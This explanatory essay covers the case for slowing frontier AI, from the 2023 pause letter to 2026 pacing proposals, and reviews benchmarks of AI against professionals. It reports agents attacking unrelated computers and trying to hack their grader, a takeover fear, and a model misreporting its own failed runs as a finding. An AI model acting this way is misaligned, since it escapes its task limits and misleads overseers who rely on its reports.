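# Human-Competitive Generative AI and the Case for Slowing Its Development

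## The argument for slowing AI and the terms it uses

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or actions in response to instructions. The best known are general-purpose models. One such model can draft a contract, debug a program and summarise a patient's notes without being rebuilt for each task. Fortune (2023) attributed this versatility to training very large models on text, images and video from the internet, which lets them do many tasks for which they had no specific training. By March 2023, such models ran ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chat and Google's Bard. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since March 2023, a growing number of researchers, public figures and company heads have argued that frontier development should slow down.

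Any proposal to slow AI development depends on the difference between training a model and using one. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its output fits the data. Training the most capable models, called frontier models, takes so much compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that only a handful of companies can attempt it. A finished model can then answer requests from millions of people, and each request takes little compute. If every company stopped training stronger models, the existing ones would still work. Hospitals that use a model to write up consultations could continue to do so, and other hospitals could still buy one. This spread of existing models into everyday use, called diffusion, needs no new frontier model.

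The line between using AI and developing it has blurred since 2023, as using today's model has become part of making the next one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

### The letter of March 2023

The modern argument starts with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute wrote that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and it asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter.

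Testing whether a model is "human-competitive" requires a definition of the term. A model is human-competitive at a task if it does the task about as well as a specified group of people, at a specified cost and reliability. The institute specified none of these. The clause would cover a model that matches a law student but not a law firm partner, as well as one that matches the partner nine times in ten but invents a precedent the tenth time. The institute cited two papers on GPT-4 as evidence. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, presented a set of demonstrations, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave exam and benchmark scores. Both papers came from interested parties, because OpenAI sold the model and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI.

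The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to bind every key developer. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would enforce them. At the same time, policymakers would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research.

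Published nine days after the open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explained that the institute sought no ban on AI research in general and no limit on systems already on the market. The institute wanted researchers to continue making existing models more accurate and reliable. Describing the letter as a call to stop AI is therefore wrong, and it overstates what people would lose from a delay. The loss includes only the benefits people miss or wait for because stronger models arrive later, not the benefits of models they already have.

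The request had weaknesses, some of which the institute conceded. When asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, it said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not give a figure. It also granted that the governance work would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months, so the pause could at best have started that work. It said six months was too short for rivals to catch up, but did not estimate how far behind they were. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Those experiments took place mostly in academic laboratories, whereas the institute's complaint about AI was that companies were racing each other.

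Another weakness, easier to see in hindsight, is that the institute tied the start of its pause to a date rather than to a test finding something dangerous in a model. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that early calls for a moratorium had no link to tests for dangerous capabilities. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, but it suggests that a conditional pause had wide support among experts, who did not necessarily back the letter's unconditional one.

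By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk. The count is weak evidence that signatories agreed on the details. The institute's staff drafted the text after consulting Bengio and a few others, and most signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Pranksters also added some false names in the first days.

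### Three premises

Written out in full, the case for slowing AI has three premises.

1. AI models match people across many tasks, or soon will.
2. Models that competent could do grave harm, and present safeguards would not contain it.
3. Slowing their development would prevent more harm than it causes.

If all three premises hold, developers should slow down. The institute supported them very unevenly, citing twelve books and papers on the risks of AI and two on competence. For the third premise, it gave a footnote listing technologies that society has held back on, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new abilities, such as making a virus spread more easily). Those examples show that people can restrain a technology, but they are not evidence about whether restraint would do more good than harm in this case.

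The conclusion does not follow from the first premise alone, though much public argument assumes it does. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for two decades, and nobody wants to slow their development. The new models' breadth is arguably what makes them more worrying than chess programs, but it also increases their potential benefits. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for a slowdown, but he also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would require very broad competence. People who expect more capable models should therefore expect to lose more by waiting for them.

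Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also considers AI highly capable, but he opposes slowing it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports him saying that the United States cannot pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters". He rejects the third premise because he thinks a slowdown would give a rival the lead, and that this would be worse than the danger the slowdown was meant to avert. Test scores could not settle his disagreement with Amodei, because it concerns the effects of a slowdown rather than what AI can do.

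Broad competence isn't necessary for grave harm either. The institute's FAQ mentions a 2022 case in which researchers showed that a narrow model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead. The second premise depends on whether a model has particular dangerous abilities and on what would prevent those abilities from causing damage. These are separate claims that need separate evidence. A model that can break into computer networks may still do little harm if its developer can reliably control it and keep it from criminals. The institute asserted that nobody, including the creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new systems, and its argument depends on that assertion at least as much as on the clause about human-competitive performance.

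The harm also has to be of a kind that slower training would reduce. The letter raised four fears: floods of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. Halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have done little about propaganda, since GPT-4 could already write it, and existing models could already take over some office work. Rules on use seem better suited to those two harms. A halt fits the last two fears much better, because they concern systems that did not yet exist.

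Nobody can judge the third premise without a specific proposal. A six-month halt to new training runs at a few American companies, a limit on the pace of development that two governments enforce, and an open-ended ban would each have different drawbacks and protect against different risks.

### Pause, pacing and prohibition

A pause halts the training of models stronger than a stated level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing limits how fast frontier capability grows without stopping that growth. A prohibition bans building a class of system until stated conditions are met.

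In practice, a pause and a prohibition differ in what happens if nobody acts. When a six-month pause ends, training resumes unless someone intervenes. Under a prohibition, work stays stopped until someone shows that the conditions for resuming are met, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build. Pacing involves no restart, so the dispute is over how much new capability to allow, how often, and after which checks. A pause that ends only when a demanding condition is met is close to a prohibition.

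Later campaigners took up all of these ideas. The Future of Life Institute moved to calling for a prohibition in its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Amodei, who had signed it, published his essay in September.

| Call | What it asked for | Main reason given | When the restraint would end |
|---|---|---|---|
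| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | A pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | Models becoming human-competitive at general tasks, in a race out of control | After at least six months |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Companies' stated goal of building systems that outperform all humans | On scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, plus strong public support |
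| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools that would make pacing possible; no slowdown yet | AI companies may be close to automating AI research | No restraint requested yet |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Pacing, starting now | AI already speeds up the building of AI; agents at OpenAI attacked outside computers | No end date; progress should leave time for safety work |

The 2025 prohibition is stricter than the 2023 pause because it has no expiry date, but narrower because it applies only to superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A model could match the average professional in most occupations without meeting that description, so a developer could go well beyond GPT-4 without breaching the ban. In its press release, the institute likewise distinguished AI tools that could help people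 flourish from the systems it wanted to stop. However, a developer may not know before a training run whether the resulting model will be superintelligent.

The two conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, because the institute did not say who would measure the scientific consensus or how strong public support would have to be. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed supporters as different as Hinton, a founder of modern AI, and Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported the campaign's own polling, which found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% backed the status quo. Sponsors' polls deserve some caution, but it is hard to attribute a gap that wide to wording alone.

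### Asking for brakes

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to pace the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, but they did not call for a slowdown. The headline of ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, misreports this, and the misreading is common. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* correctly reported that the text contains no call for a stop or a pause.

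One can support the request and still oppose any slowdown at present, and some signatories seem to hold roughly that position. Mowshowitz collected signatories' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, including those of three OpenAI employees. Dean Ball did not know whether or when slowing development might be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Micah Carroll could imagine wanting an indefinite ban in the near future. Counting all three as supporters of slowing AI now would misrepresent at least one of them.

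The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and several founders of Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. A count that Mowshowitz reproduced, with staff totals from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People who did not sign may have disagreed, or may never have seen the text. The statement is therefore good evidence that many well-placed insiders expect automated AI research soon and worry about it, but weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

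Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, found the statement too soft. He argued that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. In his view, the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking incidents while the signatories think of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. That seems reasonable for a petition, but readers can't tell from the text how likely its supporters think a disaster is.

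### From broad competence to automated research

By then, the reason for slowing down had changed. In 2023 the institute was concerned that models were getting good at general tasks and that minds like that might one day escape control. In June 2026 Anthropic focused on one ability, building AI. It defined recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said this point had not arrived and was not inevitable. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company nonetheless thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The employees expressed the same worry in their statement, that once AI does the research, capability may grow faster than people can understand or control the results.

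Amodei's essay of 12 September went beyond wanting the option to slow AI development and argued for using it. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. In June, his company had reserved that term for a system that needs no human help, but Amodei applied it to models that speed up human researchers. Neither document supports the conclusion that full autonomy arrived in the three months between them, though a reader comparing the two could easily draw it from the change in usage.

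His other reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the internet within six to twelve months. That prediction is an extrapolation and deserves less confidence than the fact that the incident happened. Even so, the incident supported the second premise with an actual failure of safeguards at a leading company, whereas in 2023 the case had rested mostly on theory and forecasts. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws drew on the same kind of evidence in a letter of 4 September, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They called the behaviour of recent models a "warning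 shot" and asked the laboratories to pace development together.

The new reasons narrow the first premise to whether a model can do AI research and how much faster the research goes as a result. It no longer matters much whether the model can match a nurse, an accountant and a translator. Critics who list jobs that AI still does badly and supporters who quote exam scores are therefore arguing about the 2023 letter rather than the 2026 argument.

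Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm they have done so. He said it does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels in the last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, so the most extreme form of his pacing does include a pause.

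Sam Altman of OpenAI voiced support on the day the essay appeared, and Elon Musk also backed it, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch its work but doesn't slow anything. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asked whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company does stand to gain from a rule that keeps companies in their current positions. Someone other than Anthropic should therefore check the facts in the essay, though this incentive is little reason to think them false.

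### Would a pause have made sense in 2023?

Amodei believes that slowing down made little sense when the institute first proposed it. It was unclear then, he writes, what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

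This argument concerns the third premise. Amodei can grant that the institute was right to see danger ahead and still hold that a pause in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing. The argument also implies that the value of a delay depends on its timing, and is greatest when dangerous behaviour is visible in the laboratory but not yet beyond control. Amodei made a related point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his essay proposing principles for legislation: the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, extra time helps only those who use it to build or govern differently.

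The bacteria comparison works well against half of what the institute had in mind, technical research on controlling advanced models, which did need more advanced models to study. The other half was to set up regulators, auditors, liability rules and a register of large computing clusters, and that work could have begun without a deceptive AI agent to study in the laboratory. The institute admitted at the time that six months would not be enough to finish, and rules written for GPT-4 might have suited its successors poorly. But in July 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development, and some of those tools were on the institute's list in March 2023.

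## Measuring whether AI matches people across tasks

Researchers can test the first premise in the case for slowing AI, that models match people across many tasks. They first have to choose a unit of work and settle what the Future of Life Institute left open in 2023: which people to compare models with, at what cost and at what reliability. Depending on these choices, the same model can appear to match professionals or fail almost every task.

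How well a model compares with people depends on which people are chosen, because skill varies widely among lawyers, designers and programmers. A model can match the typical worker in a field and still be far worse than the best experts. Most recent tests compare models with experienced professionals, a demanding standard that is sometimes higher than the quality a buyer would get from whoever was available to do the work.

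A test can compare AI with people on a question, a deliverable, a project or a job. A question takes minutes and usually has one right answer. A deliverable is a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a memo. In a project, the worker starts from a client's brief and files and must produce something the client would pay for. A job includes many projects and deliverables, and the worker also has to find out which ones need doing. Larger units are closer to what employers pay for but cost far more to grade, so there are many exam scores but almost no tests of whole jobs.

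The cost of using a model depends partly on its reliability. Running a model usually costs much less than a professional's fee, but the total should include the time someone spends finding its mistakes. A model that fails one time in five may still save money on product descriptions, because an editor can spot a bad one at a glance, but the same failure rate would be ruinous for tax returns.

### Exams

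In 2023, much of the argument about GPT-4 relied on exam results. OpenAI's technical report put the model around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. The company's previous model had scored near the bottom 10%. The bar result became famous, but fewer people noticed that the same report ranked GPT-4 below the 5th percentile in programming contests on the website Codeforces.

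Eric Martínez re-examined the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). That figure appeared to rest on a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July and tend to score lower. Martínez placed GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of July test takers and estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers. Among people who passed, and would therefore become lawyers, GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, the part that most resembles legal work. All these figures take GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 as given and change only the comparison group.

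The other paper the institute relied on, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, had no comparison group. Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft gave an early version of GPT-4 unusual problems it was unlikely to have memorised, such as drawing a unicorn in a language for technical diagrams, or proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes. They concluded that one could reasonably see the model as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with the breadth of human ability. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Such demonstrations are good evidence that a model can do something at least once, but they don't show how often it would fail.

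Exams have since become much harder, but models now score highly on several of them. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Scores that close to the maximum make it hard to tell the best models apart.

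A high score on an exam of expert knowledge is also weak evidence about most office work. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) notes that mathematics makes up 41% of that exam, and that the exam reveals almost nothing about a model's writing, project management or customer service. The title is now out of date, since Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The argument about relevance still holds, but it also means that the low scores of early 2026 were little evidence that models were bad at office work.

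### Blind comparison of finished work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on deliverables. The company recruited experienced professionals from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy to write requests based on real work and produce their own answers. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared each answer with a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using an Excel price list and World Health Organization standards that the model must look up.

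When OpenAI released the test, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in a little under half of the comparisons. Matching people would require slightly more than 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. For example, if two equally good workers tied in a tenth of comparisons, each would win or tie 55% of the time.

By 2026 several leading models were scoring around 85% on OpenAI's public tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data and tests, extended the benchmark with held-out tasks, and scores fell sharply. Grok 4.6 dropped from 86.0% to 61.8% and Claude Opus 5 from 85.6% to 62.9%. Of the five models Mercor lists, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks (78.6%) and the highest on the extended test (65.3%). Harder tasks could explain a general drop but don't readily explain the change in order. One likely explanation is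 that some developers had trained their models on the public tasks or something very similar. Mercor has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its results suggest treating 85% as an upper bound.

Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* summarises two further objections from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The first is that GDPval's requests include every detail the model needs, whereas much of real work is finding those details. The second is that the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the score depends a good deal on who happened to be grading. Another weakness is that the win rate treats all losses alike, so a memo that loses because of clumsy formatting counts the same as one that would have made the client lose a lawsuit.

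SemiAnalysis published its own test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. A model works in a simulated workplace, for up to eight hours by default, and must search for the facts itself. The best model passed 12% of the tasks, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law. The fall from 85% to 12% can't be attributed to missing context alone, because the subjects also differ. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose fields where frontier models should matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and materials science, and they call it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy. Their choice makes sense for tracking frontier models, but OpenAI's sample of occupations is better for testing the claim that AI is human-competitive at *general* tasks, because very few people design chips.

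GDPval v2, OpenAI's successor to GDPval, is built from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. These figures are evidence of improvement from one OpenAI model to another, but without a human score for comparison, they don't show whether the model matches a consultant. OpenAI also keeps the test internal, so nobody outside the company can run it on a rival's model.

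### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that somebody had already paid for. It contains 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the original work took more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. An AI agent, a model that can operate software and take many steps on its own, receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

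Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that in the first results the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects and the worst, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.8%. By July 2026 the rates had risen, though agents still failed most projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which raised the record from 6 of 240 projects to 38. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly different figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, which still circulates.

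The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better equipment as well as better models. The testers gave each agent a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor where needed. A separate critic agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This is a fair way to find out what AI can do, since businesses use such tools too.

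The testers limited spending on Fable 5 to $150 per project. A buyer who spent the full $150 every time and couldn't predict which projects would succeed would pay about $950 for each acceptable result ($150 divided by 0.158). That is more than the average professional fee of about $600, and it excludes the cost of paying someone to sort the 38 good products from the 202 bad ones. The real cost is lower because many projects finish under the limit. A buyer who knew which kinds of project the model handles well would get those projects done for about a quarter of the professional fee.

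An AI judge proved a poor substitute for the human judges. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects may show why the rates were off. Asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and pictures made from it, the agent delivered a malformed model and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem, and AI judges are bad at operating that kind of software for the same reasons AI workers are. Any high score on professional work is therefore suspect if AI did the grading.

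Design, video and audio projects make up much of the index, so an agent that is poor at interpreting images and using graphics software will do worse on it than in a typical office, where most work is text and numbers. Freelance projects are also unusually well defined, which probably helps the AI. Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, has not judged the quality of this one, marking it "not enough info". The July results also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which both came out in November.

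### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to automate its own work, starting with that of a single employee. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, its researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks that staff had done, picking ones that need planning and taste. Ho spent up to an hour on each trying to get AI agents to do it, but the agents failed all three.

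The group then ran a wider test in October, with six models and eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the output against the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. They stress that 65% is a failure, since a manager would have rejected every one of those products or sent it back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may be meeting the easy requirements and missing the hard ones.

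A model can do most of a task and still ruin the result. In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader ticking off requirements might give credit for a completed experiment, an analysis and a written report, even though the conclusion was wrong. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered for readers to take in, while the human designer had drawn a simple one.

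The November round included the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index evidently doesn't capture something that matters to employers. Hong also found that two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. A firm could therefore call those models human-competitive at that task only if it would otherwise have hired a contractor rather than used its own staff.

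Eleven tasks at one small research organisation are weak evidence about the economy. The selection also tends to leave out tasks the models can do. Hong and her colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the models will fail the remaining ones however much of the organisation's work they have taken over. The finding that "None met our employee standard" therefore applies only to the tasks still in the test and doesn't mean that AI can do none of Epoch's work.

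### Best performance and dependable performance

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but an employer also wants to know whether it will succeed next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with 544 very easy questions, which they wrote in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

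The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries across a group of variants, they got at least one right in every group. But their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required a correct answer to every variant on every run. The best of the five scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

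The exam included an original question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts, so these questions are not a random sample of easy ones. The failure rate on everyday simple questions must be much lower, and 85.8% is not a measure of AI's reliability in general. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently does carry over to other work, and it was even wider for cheaper models, at up to 80 percentage points.

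Small failure rates matter because most useful work has many steps. Suppose a task has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

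Raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of completing twenty steps, but it would add only about four correct answers on a hundred-question exam. If a reviewer instead catches and corrects half of the errors at each step, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to 60%. This is one reason a model that is useless on its own can be valuable when a person checks its work.

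Real errors are not independent, however. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests AI agents on questions about land changes in satellite images, includes results for 226 questions that each model attempted three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, sometimes right on 13 and never right on 20. Its average accuracy per attempt works out to 89%. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all three attempts right on about 70% of the questions. The actual share was 85%, because its mistakes clustered on the same few questions.

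Clustering makes the 36% too pessimistic as an average, since the failures are concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. It also makes asking again a poor remedy. On those 20 questions, Opus 5.5 gave a wrong conclusion each time, so a user who ran it three times as a check would have gained only false confidence. Weaker models were less consistent. GPT-6 Luna was right on some attempts and wrong on others for 100 of the 226 questions, so repetition would at least have exposed the problem.

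### How a model can prove a conjecture and fail a brief

In November 2026, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for ordinary research work. Much of the public confusion about AI comes from people who accept one of these facts and infer that the other must be exaggerated.

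Part of the explanation is that some kinds of work tolerate more failed attempts than others. A mathematician can let a model try an idea a thousand times, because a computer can check each formal proof step by step and reject every wrong one. Only one attempt has to succeed, and the failures use only computing time, so the proof shows the best the model can do. An employer usually gets one report and has no program that can certify it, so the outcome depends on the model's typical performance, and somebody has to read the whole report to judge its quality.

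Mathematical problems also come with a complete statement of what counts as success, while employers rarely write down their criteria. Epoch's designers, for example, know from experience that a chart should make one point, but they would have trouble listing every rule they follow. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi similarly finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted.

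Models also judge their own work poorly. The Center for AI Safety added its critic agent because agents tended to overrate their work. In Epoch's November round, models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Such models need an outside check, which the proof checker provides automatically in mathematics.

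Some failures have simpler causes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed several weaknesses of leading systems, including counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. Kelly and colleagues found that systems still had trouble with images in November, which matters for visual tasks such as designing a bathroom but not for writing a proof.

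Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the projects had taken professionals. Current agents cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. In coding, however, tasks that take people longer do tend to be harder for AI, which matters for forecasts based on the length of task a model can complete.

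### Tasks and jobs

None of these tests measures whether AI can do a job. A job combines many tasks with the work of noticing what needs doing, getting information from colleagues, dropping what no longer matters and answering for the result. A model might win 85% of comparisons on deliverables from an occupation and still be unable to replace anyone in it. If a model does nine of a job's ten tasks well, the employer still needs someone for the tenth. If the tenth task can't be separated from the others, that person also needs to understand the other nine.

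The time people save depends on how much of the job those nine tasks took up and how long it takes to check the model's work. If a report takes a person five hours to write and the model's draft takes four hours to verify and repair, the model has saved one hour. Developers who compare only the cost of running a model with a professional's wage leave out the time spent on checking and repairs.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, came closer to real working conditions with its AA-Briefcase test. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, models work on projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of scattered emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable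 results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. These missed details are rarer errors but do more harm, because the report looks finished and the reader has no reason to go back to the emails.

Requiring work to meet every criterion is a strict rule, and many human employees would fail it on some projects. Without human scores under the same rule, the model's 3% score doesn't show how far it is below a person, but it does indicate that a manager could rarely pass the work on without reading it.

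### "Jagged AGI" and stricter readings

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, asked in his newsletter One Useful Thing whether the model was AGI. He defined AGI as a system that can match most human experts in most of the thinking work people do on a computer, and noted that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Even by that definition, his answer was "almost". He called the model jagged AGI because it is at or above expert level in some places and well below it in others, often within a single task.

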